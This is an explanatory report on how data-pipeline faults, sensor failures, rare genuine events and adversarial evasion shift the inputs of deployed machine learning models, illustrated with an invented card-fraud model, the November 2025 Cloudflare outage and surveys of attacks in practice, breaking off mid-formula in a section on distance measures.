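# Outliers and adversarial attacks as causes of covariate shift in deployed machine learning

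## What covariate shift is and when corrupted inputs cause it

Covariate shift occurs when a machine learning model's inputs change but the relation between those inputs and the outcome it predicts stays the same. MIT's *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift*, a lecture on flaws in real-world data, gives the example of a self-driving car trained on the sunny streets of San Francisco and then used in snowy Boston. The camera images differ, but what counts as a pedestrian stays the same. Broken sensors, faulty software, very unusual cases and deliberate manipulation also change a deployed model's inputs, sometimes suddenly, but it is much less clear in these cases that the relation between input and outcome stays the same.

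### Training, held-out and production data

A supervised model learns from examples that pair an input x with an outcome, or label, y. In a model that screens card payments, x holds the amount, the merchant, the country and the hour, and y is whether the payment turned out to be fraud. Developers fit the model to one set of examples, the training data. In held-out validation, they count the model's errors on a second set from the same source, the held-out data, which they set aside. Production data are the inputs that arrive after release. Their labels come late or never. For example, a bank may learn of a fraud only through a manual investigation, a customer's report or a chargeback, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026).

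The held-out error rate is a sound forecast of the production error rate if every example in all three sets is drawn independently from the same joint distribution p(x, y). This is called the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption. When it fails, the held-out score still correctly measures performance, but on a population that the model no longer serves.

In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) recommend the term "dataset shift", taken from the book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), for any difference between the joint distributions of inputs x and outputs y in training and in use. Since p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x), a shift can change how often each input occurs, p(x), or the distribution of outputs for a given input, p(y|x). Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. The name comes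 from statistics, where features are called "covariates" (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021).

Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, p(y), while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, p(x|y), stays the same. A spam filter faces label shift if half the messages in its training data were spam but nine in ten are spam after release.

Concept drift, or concept shift, is a change in p(y|x), so that the same input goes with a different outcome. For example, in March 2020 people's browsing habits stayed much the same, but someone who watched travel videos was no longer likely to buy a plane ticket.

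Authors have not kept to these definitions. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected published definitions of covariate shift and found that some require p(y|x) to stay the same, some require only that the data differ, and one requires p(y|x) to change.

Covariate shift can do harm even though p(y|x), and therefore the best possible prediction for each input, stays the same. Training minimises average error over the training data, so a model with limited flexibility or limited data fits well where training inputs were dense and may fit badly where they were sparse. Under covariate shift, more inputs fall in the sparse regions. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate the harm with two classes centred at −1.5 and 1.5. They move the second centre to 0.5 and show that the optimal boundary between the classes moves too. That boundary can only move if p(y|x) changes, so their example of covariate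 shift also includes concept drift.

### Outliers and adversarial inputs

An outlier is an input that lies far from nearly all the training inputs. According to an MIT lecture, the causes include a damaged air-quality sensor, missing fields in a table, and rare events, such as an albino animal in a collection of photographs. The sensor reading is an error, but the albino animal is real and the model should get it right. The lecture advises against discarding outliers blindly. An expert may have to examine them, because it is often impossible to tell errors from real but rare inputs by the numbers alone.

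An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen or altered to make the model err. Security specialists call this attack evasion. SecurityWeek, reporting on terminology from the US standards agency NIST, describes evasion as altering an input to change the system's response. NIST's current taxonomy (2025) classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life cycle at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Evasion happens after training and works only through the inputs.

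Researchers usually limit the size of the change when they define an adversarial example. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) defines one as x′ = x + δ, where the change δ is no larger than some small ε and the model's output for x′ differs from its output for x. In images, δ is typically too faint for a person to notice. Real attackers don't have to keep the change small. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of spammers who got explicit images past automatic filters with conspicuous distortions, such as a large coloured rectangle laid over the picture.

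"Corruption" here means erroneous outliers and adversarial inputs, not outliers that are rare but genuine. Held-out data seldom or never contain either kind of corrupted input, so held-out validation gives little information about how the model handles them. Faults occur without regard to the model's weak points, and the model may still get many of the damaged inputs right. An attacker, by contrast, searches for a weak point. As Goldwasser and colleagues note, an adversary who has found a single error can simply repeat it, so a model with very few errors on held-out data can be wrong on nearly all of the attacker's traffic.

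Outliers and adversarial attacks can look very different in the data. In an invented example, a bank's model scores 10,000 card payments a day, averaging €50, and 50 of them are fraudulent. A software fault begins to deliver a random 1% of the amounts in cents instead of euros, so a €40 purchase reaches the model as 4,000. The fault affects 100 payments a day, including about one fraud every two days, and nearly doubles the recorded average. Separately, fraudsters notice that large amounts attract attention and lower theirs slightly, for example from €520 to €480. Even if all 50 frauds are lowered by this much, the average falls by only 20 cents, and none of the altered payments has to be an outlier.

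### Whether corruption is covariate shift in the strict sense

The answer turns on a distinction that Leest and colleagues borrow from the statistics of measurement. True features are the values as they are in the world. Recorded features are the values that reach the model after sensors, joins between tables and conversions of units. The cents fault leaves every true amount alone, and the chance of fraud given the true amount, p(y | true x), is what it was. The model, however, receives only the recorded amount. Provided that the fault does not itself depend on whether a payment is fraudulent,

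p(y | recorded x) = sum over all true x of p(y | true x) · p(true x | recorded x).

The fault changes the last factor, because a recorded 4,000 can now mean €40. Suppose the bank normally handles 20 payments of €3,000 to €5,000 a day, and 2 of them are fraudulent. With the fault, about 30 payments that are really €30 to €50 are also recorded in that range, and hardly any of them are fraudulent. The fraud rate among payments recorded in that range falls from 10% to about 4%. This looks like concept drift to the model's owner, although nobody's behavior has changed.

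Missing data work the same way. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, found that a regional healthcare provider's records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, while public data put the true share in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium, so the provider had no record of it. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise abruptly. The meaning of an empty vaccination field would also change, because it had usually belonged to a vaccinated patient and would now more often belong to an unvaccinated one.

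Zhou and colleagues prove that the strict definition holds if each record shows which values are missing, so long as values go missing at random or depending only on fields that are always complete. Without such flags it fails, and the loss of accuracy can be severe. In one of their constructions, columns A and B both contain the quantity that drives the outcome. Column A is almost always missing in the training data, with missing values recorded as zero, so the best linear model relies on column B. In production, column B goes missing instead. The model then does no better than guessing the average outcome, even though column A now contains the information it needs. A flag would help the bank in the same way. If every payment carried its unit, 4,000 cents and 4,000 euros would be different inputs, each with its own stable fraud rate. The model would still have to learn how to treat amounts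 in cents, which its training data never contained.

Rare genuine cases fit the strict definition best. If more customers than usual buy grand pianos, p(x) changes, but a piano purchase is no more or less likely to be fraud than before. The data can't confirm this if the training set contains no such purchases, so for far outliers, an unchanged p(y|x) is an assumption. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that a conditional probability such as p(y|x) has a unique value only where the training distribution puts some weight. If production inputs fall outside that range, the average change in p(y|x) over those inputs can take any value, depending on how one extends the training distribution's p(y|x) to them. Chen and Xia's measure therefore pairs production inputs with training inputs, mostly close ones, and compares the outcomes within each pair.

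The lowered amounts are a different case because the bank records them correctly. Say the bank normally sees 100 payments a day between €500 and €550, of which 20 are fraudulent, and 200 between €450 and €500, of which 2 are. Fraudsters then move 15 of their payments from the upper band to the lower one. The fraud rate drops from 20% to about 6% in the upper band and rises from 1% to about 8% in the lower band. The recorded features still match the true ones, but p(y|x) has changed because the fraudsters changed their behavior. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) uses the term "manifestation shift" for the medical version, in which the same disease appears differently in the body. The paper distinguishes this from acquisition shift, a change in how scanners record the body, and population shift, a change in who the patients are.

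Moreno-Torres and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about spam and fraud, where they expect adversaries to cause general dataset shift, in which any part of the distribution may change. They also classify card fraud as a problem in which the inputs cause the outcome, but the lowered amounts fit the opposite causal direction better, since the intention to defraud comes first and influences the amount.

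### Why many authors count all of it as covariate shift

Much of the literature uses the term more broadly. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) lists JPEG compression and low colour saturation under covariate shift, alongside weather and seasons. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) calls differences between scanners a common cause of covariate shift, but it also describes a change of scanner as a change in the mapping from the patient's hidden state to the image. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) includes sensor degradation and places defences against adversarial attacks in the same field. Karunanayake and colleagues treat adversarial examples as covariate shifts distinguished only by malicious intent.

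For images, it is mostly reasonable to assume that corruption changes p(x) but not the labelling rule. The label describes the picture as received, and a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after compression or a little adversarial noise. The assumption becomes less reasonable as the damage grows, because a scan too noisy to show the tumour is no longer enough to determine the diagnosis.

Goldwasser and colleagues treat naturally shifted inputs and adversarial inputs as a single problem, in which a fixed function f assigns the correct label to every possible input. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) lets an adversary corrupt any number of test examples, "but they are still labeled by f". *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* (2022) likewise holds the best possible model fixed while an adversary shifts the inputs. Some assumption linking training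 labels to test labels is unavoidable, because without any relation between them there is nothing to learn (*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, 2024).

Goldwasser and colleagues say the assumption holds in several applications but not all. Their example of where it holds is the detection of illegal images, because under US law legality depends only on the image itself, so a spammer cannot change the label by disguising the image. A payment of €480 at an electronics shop has no such fixed label, because whether it is fraud depends on who holds the card, which the model's features only partly indicate. The fixed-label theorems therefore apply well to content filters but poorly to the bank.

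### How the cause decides the remedy

The terminology matters because different kinds of shift need different remedies. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (Choi, 2026) studies cheap air-quality sensors whose readings help to predict the concentration that a reference instrument would report. In a small example adapted from Choi's, the reading is twice the concentration plus random noise with variance 1. The concentration is measured on a scale centred at zero and has mean 0 and variance 1 in the training data. After deployment, the average reading rises from 0 to 2, but the spread of the readings stays the same. At least three explanations fit the new readings equally well, but they lead to different predictions of the concentration when a sensor reads 2.

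| Explanation | What has stayed the same | Best prediction at a reading of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The concentration that each reading implies | 0.8 |
| The air is dirtier | The sensor's response to a given concentration | 1.0 |
| The sensor reads 2 too high | The air | 0 |

Choi's model covers the dirtier air and assumes a stable sensor; the faulty sensor is this report's addition. However many unlabelled readings we have, we cannot tell which row applies without knowing something about the sensor or the air.

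The usual remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to training examples that resemble production inputs, or to collect more of them. If the shift comes from a recording fault, the remedy is to repair the fault. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021) defines measurement shift as a change in the measuring system and states that restoring the original features is enough, because the model has no new distinctions to learn. Leest and colleagues also distinguish retraining after a change in the population from repairing a broken table or pipeline. In their tests, a method that assumed the wrong source of shift estimated performance less accurately than one that assumed nothing had changed.

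The bank should correct the cents fault by dividing the affected amounts by 100. If it retrained the model instead, the model would learn that a recorded 4,000 is usually harmless and would miss real €4,000 frauds once an engineer fixed the bug. When fraudsters lower their amounts, the bank has no data error to repair, and reweighting old examples would reinforce the old fraud rates. It needs fresh labels, or features that fraudsters cannot adjust so easily.

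### What reliability means

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor guide when the cases that matter are rare. A model that never flags anything classifies 99.5% of the bank's payments correctly. Suppose the real model catches 40 of the 50 frauds and wrongly flags 60 honest payments. Its recall, the share of frauds it catches, is 80%, but its accuracy is 99.3%, lower than that of the model that flags nothing. If the attack gets another 15 frauds through, recall falls to 50%, but accuracy falls only to 99.15%, a drop that would be easy to miss on a dashboard.

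Reliability also includes the model's confidence in each prediction. A model is calibrated if, among the payments to which it gives a 10% chance of fraud, about 10% are fraudulent. The cents fault breaks calibration, since only 4% of the payments given a 10% chance in the €3,000 to €5,000 band are now fraudulent. Strict covariate shift can break it too. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) constructs a two-class problem in which p(y|x) is identical before and after the shift, and trains a small neural network on a limited sample. Calibrating the network on held-out data from the old distribution gives a different result from calibrating it on labelled data from the new one.

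When the outcome is a number, such as the bank's fraud losses for the day, a model can predict an interval instead of a single figure. A valid 90% interval contains the true value nine times in ten. Conformal prediction, the technique in Choi's paper, sets the width of these intervals from the model's errors on labelled calibration data, so the 90% rate holds for data like the calibration data. When Choi applied intervals calibrated on spring data to autumn data from a real air-quality dataset, they contained the true concentration substantially less often than they should have, even with a correction for the change in conditions.

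## Working out which corruptions to expect

Nobody can test a model against every possible corruption, so the person responsible for the model needs a list of the likely ones. Most entries come from data pipeline faults, faulty sensors, rare genuine events, or people who gain from a wrong prediction. Rare genuine events are not corruption, but they belong on the list because they can look like a fault or an attack at first. For each entry, it helps to know the cause, how often it occurs, how many inputs it affects and what evidence it leaves.

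### Pipeline faults

Between the shop's till and the bank's model, a payment passes through several programs that look up, convert and combine values. Any of them can go wrong and keep running. The cents fault is easy to see in the average amount, but other faults are harder to detect.

Suppose the bank looks up each merchant's category in a separate table. A payment processor that handles a fifth of the traffic starts adding zeros to the front of its merchant numbers. The lookup finds no match, and 2,000 payments a day reach the model without a category. A count of empty fields shows this within the hour, unless the software fills them with a default such as "other".

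A stale table is harder to detect. If the nightly job that counts recent frauds at each merchant stops running, every count still looks plausible because it was correct a few days ago. The counts are wrong only for merchants whose record has changed since then. These merchants account for perhaps 3% of payments after a week, but they include the ones where fraud has just begun. The best clue is the date of the table's last update, which is usually not among the model's inputs.

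Duplicated rows can distort counts calculated from them, even when every value in each row is correct. If a terminal resends a payment after losing its connection and the bank stores both copies, the amount and merchant are right, but the count of payments on that card in the past hour is one too high.

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with duplicated rows. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, and it uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model relies on a file listing its features, which a database query regenerates every five minutes. According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers changed the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC so that users could see an additional set of underlying tables. The query selected columns by table name without specifying the database, so it began to return the underlying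 tables' columns as well, filling the file with duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, but the new file exceeded the maximum of 200 for which the software had reserved memory.

The effect depended on which version of Cloudflare's proxy (the program that forwards requests) a customer was using. The newer version crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older version returned no errors but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers on the older version who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many genuine visitors, while those who didn't use the scores saw no effect. Engineers restored an earlier version of the file, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

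This was a failure to validate an internally generated file, not covariate shift in the strict sense. The web requests had not changed, and the zeros were not the model's predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Cloudflare plans to check files from its own systems as strictly as files from users, which fits this reading. The case is still useful for an inventory of corruptions because a query that silently returns extra rows can also corrupt feature values without causing a crash.

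The same outage also had a side effect that was closer to a shift. Cloudflare's email filter temporarily lost a source of information about the reputation of IP addresses, which made it less accurate at detecting spam. Some checks on the age of new domains also did not run. Cloudflare observed no critical impact on customers. The emails had not changed, but the filter had less information about them, which is the problem of newly missing data that Zhou and colleagues analysed.

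The outage also shows that a fault can look like an attack. Engineers were updating the database cluster piece by piece, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, and the network failed, recovered and failed again. Cloudflare first suspected a huge denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a network with traffic. The suspicion grew when its status page, which runs on other companies' machines, went down by coincidence.

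Public collections of incidents are a poor guide to how often pipeline faults occur, so the bank will learn more from its own repair tickets. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that the usual definition of an AI incident centres on harm. A fault that engineers repair before it harms anyone doesn't count, and a company has little reason to publish it anyway.

### Faulty sensors

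When a sensor fails, it records the wrong value, so no earlier table holds the correct one. The number of affected inputs depends on what the devices share. A broken thermometer corrupts only its own readings, but a bad software update can corrupt the readings of every thermometer of that make. A stuck sensor repeats the same value, and a failing one leaves gaps. Slow drift may show up only as a growing difference between a sensor's readings and those of nearby sensors.

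The bank's sensors are its card terminals. If the clock in one shop's terminal is twelve hours wrong, lunchtime purchases reach the model as midnight purchases. That might affect 20 of the 10,000 daily payments, too few to move an average noticeably, but it affects every card payment at that shop.

Reports of attacks can also include sensor faults. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether they had encountered a circumvention of their AI systems. Two described image recognition errors that had led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. A dirty lens, a difficult scene and a deliberately altered road sign can all cause the same wrong turn, and the log of the vehicle's decisions may not be enough to identify the cause.

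### Rare genuine events

A classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19, because its training data contained none. Goldwasser and colleagues, who give this example, add that such cases may look normal individually and suspicious only when many similar ones arrive together.

The same can happen to the bank when a storm closes an airport and 200 stranded customers book hotel rooms abroad within two hours. Each booking is unremarkable, but the cluster is unusual and resembles the work of a gang repeating a trick that worked. The bank may not be able to tell which it is from the payment data alone, in which case someone has to check the news.

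Each kind of event is rare, but there are many kinds. If a hundred events each have a 1% chance of happening in a given month, the bank should expect one a month on average. It can identify some of them in advance from the calendar, such as holiday sales or the day tickets for a popular concert go on sale. For the rest, it can only plan for a sudden cluster of unfamiliar but legitimate payments.

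A real surge in one kind of input can also trigger a fault. In the 2022 survey, one practitioner said a single malware family became so common in the data that a new version of the detection model performed worse than the old one. The respondent blamed a badly configured filter, though the problem resembled poisoning, an attack in which someone tampers with the training data.

### People who gain from a wrong prediction

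Ordinary users, as well as criminals, can have reasons to mislead a model, and they can try to do so without any knowledge of machine learning. One respondent to Grosse and colleagues complained of users who spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances in a job search. Another had watched people test comments to learn what would trigger the abuse and spam filters, then share what they had learned.

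To find people with a motive to attack the model, a team can go through its possible errors and ask who would benefit from each one. A thief benefits if the bank approves a payment with a stolen card. A gambling site benefits if it can register as a bookshop, because its customers' payments then look less risky.

The corruptions to expect also depend on what attackers can see and do. White-box attackers have access to the model itself, while black-box attackers can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about the access their systems give to outsiders. White-box evasion was possible on 4.1% of the systems and black-box evasion on 34.6%. Query limits can also constrain attackers. Most of the published black-box attacks the paper compares need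 between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. More respondents reported allowing no queries (36.5%), fewer than 100 (about 16%) or an unlimited number (also about 16%).

The survey can't show how many systems are safe, because it relies on practitioners' own descriptions, about a quarter of respondents left at least one of the access questions unanswered, and an attacker may find a way in that the owner doesn't know of. But it suggests that attackers who know every model parameter should not be at the top of most lists.

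A thief with stolen card numbers is a black-box attacker. Every attempted payment is a query, and the bank's approval or refusal is the answer. But querying is risky, because a few refusals may get the card blocked.

### How real attackers alter their inputs

Laboratory researchers usually use gradients to find barely visible changes. They calculate from the model's parameters how the output would respond to a slight change in each input value, then change all the values in the most damaging direction. The best evidence on what attackers did in practice, at least with images, comes from a study of advertising for illegal products.

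Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, collected 4,042,698 images from two Chinese social media sites, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, between March and August 2018. Both sites ban explicit pictures, so advertisers who post them must get past automatic filters. The researchers built a tool that first selects images with text or a QR code, since advertisers need to tell customers how to contact the seller. It then finds the people in each image and checks the region around each person separately for explicit content, because advertisers must leave some of it visible to attract customers. Finally, it keeps only images that at least one of four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, fails to flag.

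It found 4,353 such images, about one in 930. The alterations were easy to see:

| Alteration | Share of the images |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlays | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because advertisers often combined methods. The alterations were crude, but 35.6% of the images got past all four detectors. That figure overstates the detectors' weakness because the tool had already discarded every image that all four caught.

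The researchers also applied some of these alterations to 250 ordinary explicit pictures. Rotating a picture by 45 degrees made it much harder for Google's and Yahoo's detectors to recognise, while rotating it by 90 or 180 degrees made little difference. An advertiser could discover this quickly by trial and error.

Yuan and colleagues then searched their collection for images with barely visible changes that evaded every detector, and found none. To check that their tool could detect such images, they made 200 with a leading gradient-based attack on Yahoo's model. The tool caught 196. They concluded that the advertisers probably relied on a fixed set of tricks rather than on gradients.

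Repetition was a more reliable sign of an attack than the size of any change. Different accounts posted one image 4,171 times, and in the largest campaign 1,238 of 1,325 images were variations on a single picture. Goldwasser and colleagues warn about this kind of repetition.

The study covers two platforms under strict censorship, so advertisers there have an unusually strong motive to disguise their pictures. A smaller check of popular Twitter posts found only 6 such images among 80,000.

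Evidence from other fields is thinner but supports the same conclusion. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) brought together researchers and practitioners, used three case studies from industry and published screenshots of 100 phishing pages that had evaded detection. On intrusion detection, which looks for attacks in network traffic, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese as observing that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients. Outsiders can't see the parameters of such a system or query it freely, and the features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't adjust each one at will. It is more practical for an attacker to change something without knowing whether the change will work.

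Attackers may optimise their changes without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses a gradient-based attack but acknowledges that real attackers may prefer to make random changes, test the results and keep the best one. This requires only a way to test changes and the patience to test many of them.

### Whether few reports mean few attacks

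Reported attacks on deployed models are rare. In the 2022 survey, 24 of the 139 practitioners had encountered some kind of circumvention, but only five described an attack on machine learning. Three of those were evasion, but two were the vehicle errors that may have been accidents, so the job applicants are the only fairly clear case. Another nine answers were too vague to classify, so the true number could be several times higher.

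Collections of incidents add more cases but no reliable rate. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier reports with new ones for a total of 32 security incidents, many of which came from a failure to follow ordinary security practice. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections, which held between 31 and more than 4,500 entries in June 2025. The larger counts are a poor measure of evasion, because most of the collections also cover other subjects, such as ethical failures or the use of AI to attack people. Five of the nine rely on public sources such as news and research papers, so they will miss attacks that companies don't disclose. Bieringer and colleagues believe that attackers increasingly exploit AI systems in practice, and they mention malware detectors that have been bypassed.

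Attacks may also be rare in the reports because victims rarely notice them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations, found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect attacks on their models or respond to them. Even with good records, the bank can learn from a customer's complaint that the model missed a fraud, but not whether the thief shaped the payment to get past the model or was lucky.

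This argument is convincing for payments, but less so for the explicit images. Yuan and colleagues searched for imperceptible changes with a tool that could detect at least one kind, and found none. The simplest explanation is that the advertisers didn't need subtle changes, because visible noise and rotation already worked and viewers didn't mind them. If filters began to catch images altered in those ways, attackers would have a reason to try something else. The evidence is also old by now, since the images date from 2018 and the survey of 271 practitioners closed in July 2023.

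An inventory of expected corruptions should begin with easy, repeated manipulations that need no knowledge of the model. Optimised attacks should be listed separately, and ranked higher if outsiders can download the model or query it without limit.

### An inventory for the payments model

The people most likely to notice an attack on a payments system often learn of it late. Fraud labels take days or weeks to arrive, according to Solozobov (2026) in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*. In the meantime, fraudsters can change their methods while keeping their payments statistically similar to honest ones. The last column of the inventory, which records who would notice each corruption, is therefore the most useful. If nobody would notice a corruption, the bank needs a check designed for that corruption.

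The bank and the figures below are invented. A real team would take the shares from its repair tickets, fraud investigations and records of past events. It could then use error-injection experiments to find out how many missed frauds and false alarms each row accounts for.

| Source | Share of payments touched | Size of the change | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault delivers amounts in cents | 1% | Amount 100 times too large | An engineer, on the first day, because the average nearly doubles |
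| Merchant lookup fails | 20% | Category missing | An engineer, within an hour, unless the software fills in a default |
| Table of recent frauds stops updating | 3% after a week | Count slightly too low | Nobody, unless someone checks the table's date |
| Bank stores some payments twice | 0.5% | One extra payment in the card's hourly count | The accounts team, when the daily totals disagree |
| Clock in one shop's terminal is wrong | 0.2% | Time of purchase 12 hours off | The shopkeeper, if the bank starts refusing customers' cards |
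| Storm strands travellers (genuine) | 2%, for one day | None in any single payment, but an unusual cluster | The fraud team, when alerts surge and customers call |
| Gambling site registers as a bookshop | 0.1% | One false category | Nobody, unless someone looks at the site |
| Fraudsters lower their amounts | 0.5% | About 8% less per payment | Fraud investigators, days or weeks later |
| Fraudsters repeat a purchase that got through | 0.2% | Little in any single payment, but many near-copies | Cardholders, when they read their statements |
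| Fraudsters test variations to find the model's weak points | 0.1% | Small changes to several features at once | Perhaps nobody; the main trace is a run of refused payments |

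## Describing how a corruption changes the input distribution

The inventory records what share of payments each corruption touches and how much it changes them. Statisticians have a standard description for each, one limiting the share of inputs that may change and the other limiting how far any input may move. A corruption can be small by one measure and large by the other, so a complete description needs both.

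P is the distribution of the data on which the bank validated its model, and Q is the distribution of the data the model receives in production. Both can be joint distributions over inputs and labels, so they can represent a payment that is still fraudulent after the thief lowers the amount. They can therefore also describe corruptions that change p(y|x), which are not covariate shift in the strict sense.

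### Replacing a fraction of the inputs

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a model of contamination in which a fraction ρ of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution R and the rest from P:

Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρR.

The cents fault fits this formula exactly. It affects a random 1% of payments, so ρ is 0.01, and R is the distribution of payments with their amounts multiplied by 100. The formula allows R to be any distribution, however different it is from that of the uncorrupted payments.

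The corresponding measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. It also equals the smallest possible share of differing pairs when inputs from P are paired with inputs from Q. If a share ρ of the inputs is contaminated, the resulting distribution is at most ρ from P, because the remaining share 1 − ρ can be paired with identical inputs.

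A small total variation distance doesn't guarantee a small ρ, because an attacker can choose which inputs to replace. In the earlier example, fraudsters moved 15 of the day's 10,000 payments out of the band from €500 to €550, which normally holds 100. The total variation distance is 0.15%. But under Huber's formula every part of P keeps at least a share 1 − ρ of its inputs, and this band kept only 85%, so ρ would have to be at least 15%. Contamination therefore describes random faults well, while total variation also covers attacks on chosen inputs. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2024) traces the total variation model to work by Donoho and Liu in 1988.

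Some other popular measures are not finite when a corruption produces values that are impossible under P. As *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P is finite only if Q gives no weight to such values. If one payment in a million arrives with a negative amount, which is impossible under P, the divergence is infinite, while the total variation distance rises by one in a million.

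### Moving every input slightly

A bounded perturbation replaces each input x with x + δ, where the size of δ is at most ε. It can change every input. The ∞-Wasserstein distance measures the resulting shift by pairing inputs from the original distribution P with inputs from the corrupted distribution Q so that the largest gap within any pair is as small as possible. The distance is the size of that gap.

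In the usual laboratory model of an adversarial attack, the attacker may move each input by up to ε. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) shows that resisting this attacker is equivalent to resisting every distribution Q within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the original input distribution P. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) shows that the largest probability such a Q can give to a set of inputs is the probability that P gives to that set extended by ε in every direction.

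For the bank, the set of interest is the region in which the model lets frauds through. Suppose the model catches 40 frauds a day, and would let each of them through if the amount were below €500. If the 40 amounts are spread evenly between €500 and €900, lowering each by €5 gets one extra fraud through every two days. If all 40 amounts are €502, the same change gets all of them through. ε is the same in both cases, but the damage also depends on how many inputs lie within ε of the model's decision boundary.

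Small changes to every input can also have innocent causes. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of tissue images from different hospitals. A difference in imaging technique shifts every image a little and creates no outliers. They distinguish three kinds of shift by how much freedom the adversary has:

- In a constant shift, every value changes by the same amount, as when a shop's terminal adds a 50-cent fee to each payment.
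- In an independent shift, the change to each value may depend on that value but not on the others.
- In a joint shift, someone can coordinate the changes across the whole batch.

Joint shifts are at least as hard to handle as independent ones, which are at least as hard as constant ones. A gang that lowers 50 fraudulent payments by €5 each could add €250 to its other purchases that day, and the bank's average payment would not change.

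### Small by one measure, large by the other

Suppose that every price ends in 99 cents and that no payment exceeds €8,000. The cents fault changes only 1% of payments, but it can turn a payment of nearly €8,000 into an input of almost 800,000. The closest amount in P is about 792,000 away. If instead a software update rounds every price up to the next euro, each amount moves by only one cent, but none of the recorded amounts occurs in P, so the total variation distance is 100%.

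| Corruption | Total variation distance | ∞-Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of amounts arrive in cents | 1% | About €792,000 |
| Every price is rounded up by one cent | 100% | €0.01 |
| Both faults occur together | 100% | About €792,000 |
| Fraudsters lower 50 payments by €5 each | At most 0.5% | At most €5 |

The effect of the rounding depends on how the model uses the amount. A one-cent change barely affects a model that treats the amount as a quantity, but a model that has learned to associate certain exact prices with gift cards can no longer use them, because the rounding removes those prices from the data. Distances are therefore only meaningful when measured on the inputs as the model receives them. Measuring distance also requires deciding how many euros are equivalent to an hour's difference in the time of purchase, and a missing merchant category has no natural distance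 from "bookshop". It is simpler to treat the failed merchant lookup as a replacement of 20% of the inputs.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes attackers who may submit any input that looks real, any input that contains required content, or any input at all. A limit on the distance from an original input doesn't fit these attackers. For example, a thief with a stolen card faces a content requirement, because the purchase must be worth stealing, but it doesn't have to be within €5 of a purchase the thief first had in mind.

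### Combining the two measures

When both software faults occur together, the total variation distance reaches its maximum and the ∞-Wasserstein distance is extremely large, but the corruption is still easy to describe. Every amount moves by at most a cent, and then 1% of them change arbitrarily. The Lévy-Prokhorov ball is the set of all distributions that this kind of two-step change can produce.

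Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, define it by pairing inputs once more. Q belongs to the ball if one can pair the inputs of P and Q so that at most a share ρ of the pairs are more than ε apart. They prove that this is the same as making two changes in turn:

1. Move each input of P by at most ε. The result is an intermediate distribution within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of P.
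2. Replace up to a fraction ρ of the intermediate distribution with anything at all. The result is within total variation distance ρ of the intermediate distribution.

For a single input x, the production value x′ is

x′ = x + n with probability at least 1 − ρ, and x′ = c otherwise,

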